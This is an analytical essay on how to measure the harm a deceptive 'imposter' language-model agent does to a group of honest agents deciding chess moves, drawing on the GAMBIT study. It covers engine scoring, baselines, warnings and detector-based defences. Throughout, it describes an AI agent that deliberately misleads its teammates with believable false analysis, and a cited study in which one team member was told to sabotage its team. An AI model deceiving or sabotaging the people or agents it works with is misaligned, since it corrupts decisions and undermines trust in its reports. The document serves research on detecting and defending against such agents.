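The number of threads can affect the search even apart from timing. In Stockfish's 2022 source code, the formula for how much to shorten unpromising lines includes the thread count. An evaluator who moves the analysis from a laptop to a server should therefore keep the thread count the same.

Time limits cause a similar problem, because a one-second search gets further on a fast computer than on a slow or busy one. Muller writes in *What makes 1-cpu program un-deterministic?* that any program that uses the clock to make search decisions will be non-deterministic. Searching to a fixed depth removes this dependence on the clock.

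Even with one thread and a fixed depth, results left in the hash table from the previous search can change the next one, because the engine reuses them and may take a different path. Roelof Berkepeis, in *stockfish different evaluation values*, got exactly the same output from one thread only after restarting the program. The command "ucinewgame" avoids the need to restart by clearing the table and whatever else the engine collected during the previous search. Without this reset, a move's score could depend on which game the evaluator analysed first.

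To check repeatability, the evaluator can score a few hundred positions twice, in a different order each time, and confirm that every score matches. This won't reveal errors that the engine makes every time. To look for those, the evaluator can rescore the same positions at a much greater depth and see how much the losses change.

### Was the scoring engine weakened?

GAMBIT's appendix describes the engine used throughout as Stockfish 16 in limited-Elo mode. Weakening the opponent made sense, because at full strength it would have beaten the agents every time. But the same program also scored the agents' moves, and deliberate mistakes in the scoring would be a serious problem.

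The paper's glossary explains the mode as a limit on the engine's search. According to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, however, the engine converts the Elo setting into a skill level, considers at least four candidate moves, adds a bonus to the scores of the weaker ones and plays the move with the highest total. Code posted in the forum thread *Stockfish randomicity* shows that one part of the bonus grows with the gap in score between a move and the best one, while the other part is random. The engine picks its move once the search reaches a depth of one plus the skill level. An Elo of 2200 corresponds to a skill level of about 5, so the engine chooses at depth 6, even if the search then continues to depth 18.

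The bonus does not appear in the scores the engine prints. In the 2022 source code, Stockfish prints the candidate moves with their ordinary scores during the search and swaps the weaker move into first place only at the end. A bug fix described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026) shows the same swap in use in July 2026. Version 16 came out between these dates, so it very probably works the same way.

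GAMBIT's appendix lists one group of settings for both of the engine's jobs, so it is unclear whether the limit was on when the engine scored the candidates. The limit makes no difference if the software read the scores from the printed list. If the software instead treated the engine's final choice as the best move, the limit may have made the engine choose a worse move, and losses measured against that move would be too small. The software probably used the printed scores, since it needed a ranked list of 20 moves to sort them into tiers. Anyone with the game records can settle the question by rescoring a sample of positions with the limit off, which requires no calls to a language model.

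According to the appendix, the software played the engine's top move on the opponent's turns. If it had taken that move from the printed list, the opponent would have played at full strength. The results make this unlikely. The agent playing alone lost an average of 31.5 centipawns a move and still finished level in the median game. It could hardly have done that against an opponent that made almost no mistakes.

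Even so, the opponent may not have played at exactly 2200. Stockfish's developers calibrated the Elo settings in games with two minutes per player and an extra second per move, not in searches to a fixed depth. Listing 20 moves instead of the usual four also adds more bad moves that the engine could play because of the random bonus. The 2200 rating is therefore less certain, but this favours neither group because both faced an opponent with the same settings.

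### Converting centipawns into winning chances

Losing 100 centipawns matters more in a close game than in one that is nearly decided. Lichess uses a formula that takes this into account, and Kolasani and colleagues adopted it for LLM Chess. For a score of *c* centipawns, it is

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × *c*)) − 1).

The result is 50 for a level position and approaches 100 or 0 as one side gets further ahead. A fall in the engine's score from 0 to −100 lowers the result by 9.1 percentage points, while a fall from +600 to +500 lowers it by only 3.8, although the centipawn loss is the same.

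How much the two GAMBIT moves harm the group therefore depends on how good its position was before it played them. The table below applies the formula to each move's loss from five possible starting points.

| Score of the best move | Points lost by a move that loses 351 centipawns | Points lost by a move that loses 600 centipawns |
|---|---|---|
| +600 | 18.7 | 40.1 |
| +300 | 29.8 | 50.2 |
| 0 | 28.5 | 40.1 |
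| −300 | 16.5 | 21.4 |
| −600 | 7.0 | 8.7 |

Lichess calls a move a blunder if it loses at least 30 points, a mistake if it loses at least 20, and an inaccuracy if it loses at least 10. A loss of 600 centipawns is therefore a blunder if the group was level, but not even an inaccuracy if the group was already 600 centipawns behind.

The "winning chance" formula gives 50 percent for positions that strong players usually draw, so the result is better read as an expected score in which a draw counts as half a win. The formula also assumes that the players convert their advantages about as reliably as the players in the human games Lichess fitted it to.

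Another option is to use Stockfish's estimates of how often a position leads to a win, a draw or a loss. The expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. The economist Mehmet Ismail uses the term "game point loss" for the drop in expected score between the best move and the move played. In one example in Stockfish's manual, a score of +58 comes with 140 wins, 859 draws and one loss per thousand games, which gives an expected score of about 0.57. A move that reduced this to 0.50, the expected score of an even position, would have a game point loss of about 0.07.

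These estimates come from games that Stockfish played against itself, at one minute per player plus 0.6 seconds a move. At that strength, Stockfish wins from small advantages far more often than people do. In version 16, a score of +100 still means a 50 percent chance of winning. If nearly all the remaining games are draws, a player at −100 can expect about 0.25 points, so falling from 0 to −100 lowers the expected score by 25 percentage points. Under the Lichess formula, the same fall lowers it by 9.1 percentage points.

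For agents that play roughly at the level of a strong human, the Lichess formula is probably more accurate. A curve fitted to the agents' own games would be better still, but fitting it would require many games played to the end, and GAMBIT stops its games early. Using raw centipawns avoids the choice of a curve but treats every 100 centipawns as equally important. A practical solution is to report results both with and without a curve, and to be suspicious of any finding that appears in only one set.

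### Why losses shrink in lost positions

Under the Lichess formula, a group that is already losing badly has few points left to lose. A position at −230 is worth 30 points, and a blunder requires a loss of 30 points, so no move from a worse position can be a blunder. Below about −597, no move can even be an inaccuracy. In the games with the later imposter, the group's median final evaluation was −284.5, so in at least half of those games the group finished in a position where no move could have counted as a blunder.

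This can make a badly harmed group look careful. Suppose an imposter talks a group into losing 600 centipawns early in a level game, and the group then keeps playing moves that lose 50 centipawns each. Each of these moves loses 1.5 points at −600, compared with 4.6 points at 0. The group is playing no better, but its measured loss per move is about a third of what it would be in a level position. An evaluator who scored only the second half of each game could conclude that the imposter had improved the group's play.

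Capping the scores has the same effect in centipawns. With a cap of −1,000, a group whose best move scores −900 can't lose more than 100, and a group whose best move is already below the cap can't lose anything. Without a cap, the loss can be overstated. If one hopeless move scores −1,200 and another −1,700, choosing the second counts as a loss of 500 even though the game is lost either way. Le Mercier and colleagues' cap on the loss would still count all 500. A lower average loss after a collapse may therefore come from how the evaluator treats extreme scores.

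To see whether this has happened, an evaluator can record the score of the best move on every turn and report losses separately for positions in which the group was well ahead, roughly level or well behind. The evaluator should classify each position by its score before the move, so that a move that ruins a level game is counted under level positions. Discarding every game that ended badly would remove the decisions the evaluator is looking for.

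### Ranking players with an imperfect engine

Even perfectly repeatable engine scores contain errors, but these errors do not necessarily change which player comes out ahead. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko ranked the world chess champions by how far their moves fell short of the choices of Crafty, an engine rated lower than many of those champions. In *How Trustworthy is Crafty's Analysis of World Chess Champions?* (2008), Guid, Aritz Pérez and Bratko concluded that a stronger program, a deeper search or more positions would probably not have changed the order of at least the highest-placed players.

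As with a biased AI judge, engine mistakes that raise every player's average loss equally don't change the ranking. The ranking goes wrong when the mistakes favour one player, for example because that player prefers the kind of position the engine scores too highly. This is less of a worry in GAMBIT than in comparisons of world champions, since all the agents run on one model and all the candidate moves come from Stockfish.

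The pushed moves are a possible exception. An imposter looks for bad moves that seem reasonable, and a shallow search could misjudge those more often than obvious errors. If it scored them too generously, the imposter would appear less harmful than it was. The evaluator can check by rescoring the pushed moves and a similar number of honest agents' recommendations at a greater depth. The comparison is unreliable only if the scores of the pushed moves change more than the others, or in a different direction.

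Researchers have used engine scores to study human decisions for years. Steffen Künn, Juan Palacios and Nico Pestel, in *Indoor Air Quality and Strategic Decision Making* (2023), compared tournament players' moves with an engine's and found that the players made more errors when the air in the room contained more fine particles. The engine can misjudge some moves in such a study, as long as its mistakes are unrelated to the air quality. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo use engine scores to model how likely a player is to choose each move. The model uses scaled differences between the scores, so it too avoids treating every centipawn as equal.

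Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan avoided engine errors in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) by using only positions that endgame tablebases cover, taken from several million games. They tried to predict players' errors from skill, the time available and the difficulty of the position. Difficulty was by far the best predictor. So even with a perfect oracle, a group can have a higher average loss simply because it faced harder positions.

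## Comparisons that separate the imposter's effect from other causes

Because the cost of a decision does not show who caused it, an evaluator has to measure an imposter's harm as a difference between two groups:

harm = average cost with the imposter − average cost in the same group without the imposter

For final evaluations, where higher is better, the subtraction is reversed. In both cases, it is hard to find "the same group" for comparison. Any other difference between the two groups, such as an easier opening or a stronger model, can change the result and look like harm. An evaluator therefore needs several comparison groups, each testing a different explanation for the bad decisions.

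### The GAMBIT comparison groups

The main baseline is an honest group, with no imposter. Comparing against it rules out the explanation that a group plays badly because chess is hard, or because discussion misleads even honest agents. A lone agent serves as a second baseline, which shows whether playing as a group helps at all.

Including a weak but honest member in the group tests whether any weak member would have done as much damage as the imposter. On each turn, Le Mercier and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen Gemini agent with xAI's Grok 4.1, running without step-by-step reasoning. Playing alone against an opponent rated only 1320, Grok had a median final evaluation of −1,000, which is the bottom of the scale and the same result as a program that picked moves at random.

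A warned group consists of four honest agents instructed to watch for an imposter, although there is none. It shows how much harm suspicion alone causes, which matters whenever an evaluator tells the agents about imposters.

The researchers also combined the warning with a weak member and with each version of the imposter. Each group played 20 games.

| Group | Median final evaluation | Difference from the honest group |
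|---|---|---|
| Honest group | +198 | – |
| Single agent | 0 | −198 |
| Weak honest member | +91 | −107 |
| Early imposter | −116 | −314 |
| Later imposter | −284.5 | −482.5 |
| Warned, no imposter | +46.5 | −151.5 |
| Warned, weak honest member | +64 | −134 |
| Warned, early imposter | +72 | −126 |
| Warned, later imposter | +145 | −53 |

The single agent scored exactly 0 partly because the researchers used its games to set the opponent's difficulty. It also had a larger thinking budget than each member of the honest group, although the group made 12 model calls per turn and the single agent made one. The 198-centipawn difference between them therefore shows the benefit of this particular group over this particular single agent, and does not isolate the effect of discussion.

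The group with the early imposter did 116 centipawns worse than the single agent and 314 centipawns worse than the honest group. Only the larger figure estimates the imposter's effect, because it includes the advantage the group would have had without the imposter.

### Why the best member is the wrong baseline

Even without an imposter, a group can fall well short of the best decision any member would have made alone, so comparing its decision with that standard doesn't isolate the imposter's effect. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, formed teams of four language models with different strengths, let them talk for four rounds and had a randomly chosen member give the team's answer. On five benchmarks, the teams scored 8.1 to 37.6 percent below what they would have scored if they had answered correctly whenever at least one member had the right answer.

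The largest gap was on text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. At least one member had the right answer 46.5 percent of the time, but the teams answered only 29 percent correctly, which is 37.6 percent lower. Telling the teams which member had the most expertise on each question raised their accuracy to 35 percent.

Suppose an imposter joined such a team and accuracy fell from 29 to 26 percent. The team would then be 20.5 points less accurate than its best member, but it was already 17.5 points behind before the imposter joined, so the imposter accounts for 3 points of the gap.

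The standard is also higher than any one member could reach, because the "best member" changes from question to question and lucky guesses count. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one is right 68 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁴), but the team cannot tell which one.

Pappu and colleagues avoided this problem in their ranking tasks by making one member the expert. In Lost at Sea, the agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a fire on a yacht, and the expert has the US Coast Guard's assessment of each item. The teams' errors were 55.6 percent larger than the expert's, and 58.6 percent larger when the teams knew who the expert was. Transcripts from a similar task, about a crash on the Moon, show why. Members who knew less tended to propose a compromise instead of deferring to the expert, and teams that compromised more did worse.

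In a separate test of the same teams without an expert, the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to harm the team's performance, but the results barely changed. Pappu and colleagues suspect that compromise reduces a saboteur's influence just as it reduces an expert's. If they are right, the best-member baseline is especially misleading, because the groups that perform furthest below their best member may be the ones an imposter can harm least.

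### Starting every group from the same openings

Some openings are harder to play than others. If a group with an imposter drew harder ones by chance, it would do worse for reasons unrelated to the imposter. Twenty games are too few to assume that these differences will average out.

In GAMBIT, every group plays the same 20 openings and alternates between White and Black in the same order. An evaluator can therefore compare game 7 with the imposter to game 7 without it, and any effect the opening had on both results cancels out.

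Suppose final evaluations have a standard deviation of σ in both groups, and results from the same opening have a correlation of ρ. The standard error of the average difference over *n* openings is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/*n*).

The single agent's final evaluations had a standard deviation of about 576 centipawns. With 20 games per group and unrelated openings, the correlation ρ between the groups' results is zero, and the standard error of the difference between their means is 182 centipawns. If sharing openings raised ρ to 0.5, the standard error would fall to 129, the same reduction as doubling the number of games. The real correlation may well be lower, because the agents don't always give the same answers and the weakened opponent makes random mistakes.

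Subtracting one group's median from another's discards the pairing of games. Suppose an honest group finishes three games at 0, +100 and +300 centipawns, and a group with an imposter finishes the same three at −300, +90 and +100. The medians are +100 and +90, a difference of 10. Game by game, the imposter's group is worse by 300, 10 and 200, so the median of the paired differences is 200. The GAMBIT table gives differences between medians, so an evaluator with the game records should also look at the paired results.

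Groups that start from the same opening stay in the same position only until they or their opponents choose different moves. After that, a group that has made a bad move may face harder decisions. This added difficulty is part of the imposter's effect on the whole game, but it makes the groups' later decisions harder to compare.

An evaluator can measure an imposter's effect on single decisions by taking positions from the honest group's games and having the group decide each one several times, with and without an imposter. GAMBIT is well suited to this because its agents see only the current position, so an agent given a position from the middle of a game has the same information it would have had during that game. If a group remembers earlier discussions, the evaluator would have to restore those too.

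### How much of the harm comes from deception?

Replacing one honest agent with a weak one lowers the group's result by 198 − 91 = 107 centipawns. Replacing that agent with the early imposter instead lowers it by 198 − (−116) = 314. Le Mercier and colleagues attribute the difference of 207 to deception, because weak play alone does not account for it. The later imposter lowers the result by 482.5, and subtracting the same 107 leaves 375.5.

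The comparison rules out the explanation that any unhelpful member does as much damage as the imposter, because the two groups should then have finished at about the same level. But the weak member and the imposter differ in more than their intentions.

The imposter runs on Gemini, and the weak member runs on Grok without reasoning. The imposter plays far better chess and writes like the other three members. Its arguments may convince the others because they sound competent, and a sincere Gemini agent with a mistaken view might be equally convincing. The weak member's errors may be so obvious that the others ignore it.

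Le Mercier and colleagues also gave the imposter a medium thinking budget, compared with a low one for the honest agents, and extra private calls to the model. They call the larger budget fair compensation for having to assess the position and deceive the group at once. This is a reasonable way to build a strong imposter, but part of the 207 could come from the additional thinking.

The two members also gave different amounts of bad advice. The early imposter recommended a move other than the best one in 355 of 399 turns, or 89 percent. A member choosing at random among four moves would do so 75 percent of the time. Even if the others trusted both members equally, the imposter would have more chances to mislead them.

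Replacing a competent member with either an imposter or a weak member removes a competent voter, so some of that loss cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. But a weak member can read the others' analyses and vote for their move, while the imposter always votes for the move it is pushing. The imposter's vote can turn a two-to-one majority among the honest agents into a tie, even if it has persuaded no one.

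Losing a competent voter may not matter much in itself. Le Mercier and colleagues also used the final evaluation to judge a defence in which software silently expelled members that a detector had flagged. With this defence, the median final evaluation against the later imposter rose from −284.5 to +262. The software expelled the imposter in 89 percent of the games, after seven decisions on average, and the other three agents played on without a replacement. They finished no worse than the honest group of four, which suggests that the imposter's vote did more harm than the lack of a fourth vote.

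Chance could also account for part of the 207. The researchers ran another imposter-free group whose agents saw a detector's report about their teammates before the final vote. Its median was +93, which is 105 below the honest group's and almost the same as that of the group with the weak member. The report can explain little of this gap, because the agents had usually settled on their worst moves before they saw it. In that group and a similar warned one, 16 of the 17 worst-tier moves had majority support before the report appeared. Two groups of honest agents under nearly the same conditions therefore differed by about as much as the drop attributed to the weak member.

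The 207 is the gap between +91 and −116, so the honest group's result cancels out. But those two medians also come from 20 games each and may be just as variable. The researchers' joint test of several measures did not distinguish the group with the weak member from the honest group, so even the 107 is uncertain.

A better control would be a sincere agent that gives the same bad advice. An evaluator could run an imposter on a set of positions and record the moves it recommends. For each position, an honest Gemini agent with the same thinking budget would then receive a false but believable analysis that makes the imposter's move look best, and would argue for that move in good faith. Both agents would have the same ability and recommend the same moves, so any further damage by the imposter would come from deception, such as arguments chosen to mislead. If both did equal damage, the danger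 would come from competent agents confidently giving bad advice, whatever their intentions.

Two simpler groups would separate the effect of the imposter's vote from the effect of its arguments. The first has only three honest agents. The second adds a fourth vote for the move the imposter would push, with no message attached. The difference between these groups measures the effect of the vote alone, and comparing the second group with one that has the full imposter shows what the arguments add.

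### What a warning does to the baseline

The warned group without an imposter finished at +46.5, which was 151.5 below the honest group. By this measure, the warning did more harm than the weak member did. Le Mercier and colleagues found agents accusing honest teammates and one agent concluding that it must be the imposter itself. The warned agents also spent more of their thinking on whom to trust. Yet they chose the best move about as often as the honest group, so some of the difference in final evaluations may be due to chance.

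An evaluator who warns the agents has to compare them with a warned group that has no imposter, or the effects of the warning and the imposter will be mixed together. In GAMBIT, the warned group facing the later imposter finished at +145 centipawns, which is a harm of 53 compared with the unwarned honest group but a gain of 98.5 compared with the warned group that had no imposter.

The early imposter also seems to have helped a warned group, by 25.5 centipawns, and the weak member by 17.5. Le Mercier and colleagues explain this by arguing that suspicious agents look for a culprit. If one member gives visibly bad advice, the others direct their suspicion at that member and can get on with the game. In one game with a weak member and no imposter, all three Gemini agents labelled the Grok agent deceptive.

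The explanation is plausible, but these gains are no larger than the 105-centipawn difference between the two honest groups, so they are not good evidence that a warned group benefits from having an imposter. They do show how much the estimate of harm can depend on the baseline.

Measuring whether the warning helps against an imposter requires a different subtraction, the warned group's median minus the unwarned group's. With the later imposter, warning the group raised the median from −284.5 to +145, an improvement of 429.5. With the early imposter, the median rose from −116 to +72, but the unwarned group had a first-generation imposter and the warned group a second-generation one, so the improvement of 188 cannot be credited to the warning alone.

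### When a hostile member provokes correction

Bad advice can make the other agents look more carefully. Le Mercier and colleagues counted how often the group's first choice, based on the agents' initial analyses, changed after the agents read one another's work.

| | Honest group | Early imposter |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 314 | 399 |
| First choices revised | 72 (22.9%) | 152 (38.1%) |
| Revisions that led to a better tier | 46 (63.9%) | 130 (85.5%) |

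Revisions that led to a better tier rose from 14.6 percent of all turns in the honest group to 32.6 percent with the imposter, while other revisions fell from 8.3 to 5.5 percent. Le Mercier and colleagues take this as a sign that honest agents notice something odd, re-examine the position and correct themselves.

Some of these corrections probably only undid damage by the imposter. Its false analysis is among the initial ones, so it can make a bad move the first choice, which a revision is then more likely to improve. An evaluator could test this by working out the first choice without the imposter's analysis. If the honest agents still improved on that choice more often than agents in an honest group improved on theirs, the imposter would have provoked additional scrutiny.

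A group can correct itself more often and still make worse decisions overall. The group with the early imposter made more than twice as many improving revisions per turn but finished 314 centipawns lower. Whether a group successfully resisted an imposter should therefore be judged by the cost of its final decisions, though the revision rate helps explain how it resisted.

### The price and windfall of malice

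Long before there were groups of language models, game theorists studied what happens when some participants in a system of selfish players set out to harm the others. They usually start from an equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Selfish players can end up in an equilibrium that is bad for all of them. The price of anarchy measures how bad this can get by dividing the total cost in the worst equilibrium by the lowest total cost the players could have achieved together.

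In *When Selfish Meets Evil*, Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) introduced the price of malice to measure how malicious players change the outcome among selfish ones. They studied a computer network in which each owner decides whether to install anti-virus software, and a virus then spreads from a random computer to unprotected neighbours. Malicious players can make the outcome worse, but they can also improve it if the selfish owners are very risk-averse, because fear of the malicious players leads more owners to protect their computers.

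The original price of malice is a ratio. Its numerator is the worst-case cost with malicious players divided by the best possible cost without them, and its denominator is the ordinary price of anarchy. A value above 1 means malice makes the worst case worse. However, the two worst cases may come from different networks, so the ratio does not necessarily compare the same system with and without malicious players.

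Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, used a definition closer to the comparison an evaluator needs. They take one road network, turn a small share ε of its traffic malicious and measure how the delay *D* of the remaining drivers changes:

price of malice = (*D*(ε) − *D*(0)) / (ε × *D*(0)), as ε approaches zero.

The price of malice is positive when malicious traffic slows other traffic down and negative when it speeds other traffic up. Babaioff and colleagues call the negative case the windfall of malice.

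They also outline a game with three players who can collaborate, defect or inspect. It could describe three factories on a lake, with numbers added for illustration. Each factory can treat its waste, dump it or inspect the others. Dumping saves a factory 1 unit but costs each of the others 4. An inspection costs the inspector 5 and each of the others 5 in lost working time, and any factory caught dumping pays a fine of 2.

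If every factory considers only its own costs, none of them inspect and all of them dump. Each factory suffers 8 units of damage from the others and saves 1, so its net loss is 7, and the three factories lose 21 in total.

Now suppose one factory wants only to hurt the other two. An inspection costs each of them at least 5, while dumping would cost them only 4, so the malicious factory inspects. The others stop dumping because the fine is larger than the saving. Each factory now pays 5, so the total cost falls to 15. Everyone is better off than before, even though the malicious factory made the single choice that does the most harm. The total would be 0 if all three treated their waste and nobody inspected.

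Malicious drivers can either speed up or slow down the others in road networks as well. In one network that Babaioff and colleagues construct, the malicious drivers clog every road that congestion can slow down. The others switch to routes where they delay each other less, and their delay falls from 1.5 to 1.5 − ε/6, where ε is the malicious share of traffic. With 6 percent malicious traffic, the delay is 1.49. In another network, with five parallel roads, the malicious drivers can loop back and use all five in one trip. If delays are proportional to traffic, making 1 percent of it malicious slows the others by 4 percent.

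Both networks model traffic as a continuous stream in which each driver is negligibly small, unlike a group of four agents. But the windfall does not depend on having so many players. Gairing (2008), in *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, studied games with a finite number of players, each malicious with some probability, and found that the possibility of malice can reduce the average cost to the selfish players in the worst equilibrium.

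The mechanism does not apply directly to GAMBIT. Malice helps the factories and drivers by discouraging selfish choices, but the honest chess agents already share a goal. A hostile member could help them only in another way, for example by making them check their analyses more carefully or by drawing suspicion away from honest teammates. Still, the theory shows that a hostile member may raise or lower the cost to the others, even if it always picks the most harmful option available.

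## Combining the costs of single moves into a verdict

Once every move has a cost, the evaluator has to combine several hundred costs per group into a verdict on whether the imposter did harm. In GAMBIT, the verdict can depend on how the evaluator combines them. The group with the later imposter lost more centipawns per move than the group with the early imposter and had a much lower median final evaluation, but its mean final evaluation was slightly higher.

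### How losses add up over a game

Take all scores from the group's side, and return to the turn in which the best move scored +40 and the group played a move at −60, losing 100 centipawns. Suppose the engine then searches the new position and finds that the opponent's best reply would leave the group at −70. This re-scoring changes the score by −10 although nobody has moved. The opponent misses that reply and plays one that leaves the group at −30, so the opponent loses 40. On the group's next turn, another search puts its best move at −25, a change of +5. Together, these steps give

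40 − 100 − 10 + 40 + 5 = −25.

The next turn starts from −25, so each turn begins where the last one ended. Adding up all the turns of a game gives

final evaluation = starting evaluation − the group's losses + the opponent's losses + changes from re-scoring.

This equation always holds because the last term is whatever the others leave over. It is useful for comparing two groups that play from the same openings, since their starting evaluations are equal. If the opponent's losses and the re-scoring are also similar on average, a group that loses 300 centipawns more per game should finish with an evaluation 300 centipawns lower.

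### Checking the equation on GAMBIT

The honest group lost an average of 20.7 centipawns per move over 314 moves in 20 games, or 20.7 × 314 / 20 = 325 centipawns per game. The table repeats this calculation for other groups, using figures from Le Mercier and colleagues. Its last column adds the losses back to the mean final evaluation. By the equation, that sum is the combined contribution of the starting evaluation, the opponent's losses and re-scoring.

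| Group | Moves | Loss per move | Loss per game | Mean final evaluation | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest group | 314 | 20.7 | 325 | +270.7 | 596 |
| Single agent | 400 | 31.5 | 630 | −7.8 | 622 |
| Early imposter | 399 | 33.9 | 676 | −89.9 | 586 |
| Later imposter | 395 | 39.9 | 788 | −58.9 | 729 |

The group with the early imposter lost 351 centipawns more per game than the honest group and finished 361 lower on average. The single agent lost 305 more than the honest group and finished 279 lower. In these three rows, the other terms add about 600 centipawns per game, probably mostly from the weakened opponent's mistakes, since openings usually lead to fairly level positions.

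The equation fits the later imposter less well. Its group lost 463 more per game than the honest group, but its mean final evaluation was only 330 lower. The gap between the medians, 482.5, is closer to 463 only by coincidence. The equation works for means because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, which is not true of medians.

Part of the additional loss comes from playing more moves. Only 14 of the honest group's 20 games reached the 20th move, so it had fewer chances to make mistakes. Of the 351 centipawns, (33.9 − 20.7) × 399 / 20 = 263 come from losing more on each move. The other 88 are the extra amount the honest group would have lost at its usual rate if it had played as many moves. For the later imposter, the corresponding figures are 379 and 84. To tell whether the decisions became worse, an evaluator should compare losses per move rather than per game.

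### Where the missing centipawns can go

For the later imposter, the additional losses and the gap in mean final evaluation differ by 133 centipawns per game. Limits on the scores could explain some of this difference. GAMBIT's final evaluations go no lower than −1,000. If a group at −900 plays a move that scores −1,700, its loss is 800, but its final evaluation can fall by only 100. A group that keeps making mistakes in hopeless positions therefore accumulates losses that don't affect its result. The same can happen to a group that wastes part of an overwhelming advantage and still wins.

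The cap on single losses has the opposite effect. In one game described by Le Mercier and colleagues, the imposter steered the group away from a forced checkmate, and a won position became a lost one. With checkmates scored at ±1,000, such a move can change the evaluation by 2,000 centipawns, but the cap limits the recorded loss to 1,000. Because the cap makes losses too small for the final result, it cannot explain the mismatch in the later imposter's games, where the losses are too large.

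Games that end early also complicate the comparison. A checkmate can move the final evaluation to the end of the scale, even if the score was more moderate a few moves before. GAMBIT's agents cannot see earlier moves, so they might repeat a position three times, which would let either side claim a draw even if the engine gives the last position a high score. An evaluator should record how each game ended and decide beforehand what score to give a draw.

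Early endings can also distort a graph of the game. Le Mercier and colleagues plot the median evaluation after each move, and finished games drop out of the later medians. If a group wins some games quickly, the later part of its curve leaves out those wins. Carrying each finished game's result forward avoids this.

Finally, the opponent may have made more mistakes against this group. Over 20 games, 133 centipawns per game comes to 2,660, or about five errors the size of a typical worst-tier move. GAMBIT's software tracks the opponent's losses, so anyone with the game records can check this explanation.

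### Reducing the effect of the opponent's luck

Poker researchers have worked on a similar problem for years, because luck can hide large differences in skill. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) gives the example of the program Libratus, whose evaluation took four professional players 20 days and had a prize pool of $200,000.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced a method that needs far fewer hands. It corrects a result for chance events, and for the choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. In the notation of *PokerSkill* (2026), the correction takes the form

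adjusted result = result − Σ (expected result after the action − expected result before it).

Each term is positive when an action turns out better than expected and negative when it turns out worse. The terms average to zero, so the correction removes luck without changing the expected result. Burch and colleagues found that it reduced the number of poker hands required by more than a factor of ten. In *PokerSkill*'s tests, 5,000 hands with the correction were about as informative as 150,000 without it.

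The same idea could work in GAMBIT, because the weakened opponent chooses its moves partly at random. An evaluator can run the opponent many times on the same position to estimate how often it chooses each reply. Suppose that half the time it plays a reply that leaves the group at −20, and half the time it plays one that leaves the group at +60. The average is +20, so the evaluator subtracts 40 from the final evaluation if the opponent played the +60 reply in the actual game, and adds 40 if it played the −20 reply. This requires a lot of chess engine time but no calls to a language model.

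The simpler correction of subtracting all the opponent's losses would remove too much. A strong group may cause some of those losses by creating positions in which the opponent is likely to make mistakes, and the group should get credit for them in the final result.

### What each summary can miss

Suppose an otherwise perfect group plays two games of 20 moves. In one, a single move loses 600 centipawns. In the other, every move loses 30. Both games have the same total loss, but the usual ways of summarizing them give very different results.

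| | One move loses 600 | Every move loses 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss per move | 30 | 30 |
| Best-move rate | 95% | 0% |
| Share of moves losing at least 400 | 5% | 0% |
| Effect on the final evaluation, other things equal | −600 | −600 |

The best-move rate is the worst at detecting damage from a few blunders. An imposter that persuades the group once every 20 moves can lower the rate by at most 5 percentage points. If each of those moves loses 514 centipawns, the median for a worst-tier move, the mean loss rises by almost 26 centipawns, which is more than the honest group's mean loss.

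Rare errors seem to account for much of the early imposter's damage. Its group played eight worst-tier moves out of 399, while the honest group played one out of 314. If the eight were of typical size, they lost about 206 centipawns per game. The honest group's one such move lost less than 400 centipawns in total, or under 20 per game. The difference is therefore at least 186 centipawns per game, more than half of the extra 351 that the imposter's group lost.

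Counting large errors would catch this damage but miss a steady series of small ones. The count also depends on how a large error is defined. The single agent played six worst-tier moves but made nine blunders of at least 400 centipawns, so at least three of its blunders came from a better tier. The honest group's only worst-tier move was not a blunder. The two measures differ because Le Mercier and colleagues assign tiers by comparing the moves available in a position, and sometimes even the second- or third-best move is terrible.

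In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, people blundered more often when more of the legal moves were blunders, so an evaluator can report how many large errors were available alongside how many the group made.

Mean loss counts both small and large errors, but it has the weaknesses of centipawns. It gives every centipawn the same weight, and it shrinks in positions that are already lost.

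The final evaluation shows whether the damage lasted until the end of the game. Le Mercier and colleagues chose it as their main outcome because it combines the effects of all 20 decisions in one number. But it may show no damage if the group blunders and the opponent fails to notice.

### When the mean and the median disagree

Le Mercier and colleagues mostly discuss median final evaluations, but the means sometimes lead to a different conclusion. The table below includes several defences against the later imposter, all based on a detector that estimates how likely each agent is to be an imposter.

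| Group | Median final evaluation | Mean final evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest group | +198 | +270.7 |
| Early imposter | −116 | −89.9 |
| Later imposter, no defence | −284.5 | −58.9 |
| Later imposter, agents see the detector's report | +30.5 | −28.4 |
| Later imposter, report without advice on whom to follow | +0.5 | −10.2 |
| Later imposter, software ignores flagged agents for one turn | −171.5 | −21.2 |
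| Later imposter, software expels flagged agents | +262 | +221.3 |

The later imposter did 168.5 centipawns more damage than the early one by the median, but 31 less by the mean. Showing the agents the detector's report seems to repair most of the damage by the median, which rises by 315, but the mean rises by only 30.5.

The difference comes from how the results are distributed. With 20 games, the median is the average of the 10th and 11th results. For the later imposter it was −284.5, so the ten lowest results were all −284.5 or worse. For the mean to be −58.9, the ten highest must have averaged at least +167. The group evidently did badly in many games and well in several others.

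A few games can move the median a long way when results split like this. Suppose 11 games finish at −300 and nine at +300, giving a median of −300 and a mean of −30. If two of the −300 games finish at +300 instead, the median jumps to +300, while the mean rises only to +30. Judged by the median, a defence that helped in two games out of 20 would seem to have rescued the group completely. The three defences with means between −28.4 and −10.2 may be a real example, because their medians range from −171.5 to +30.5.

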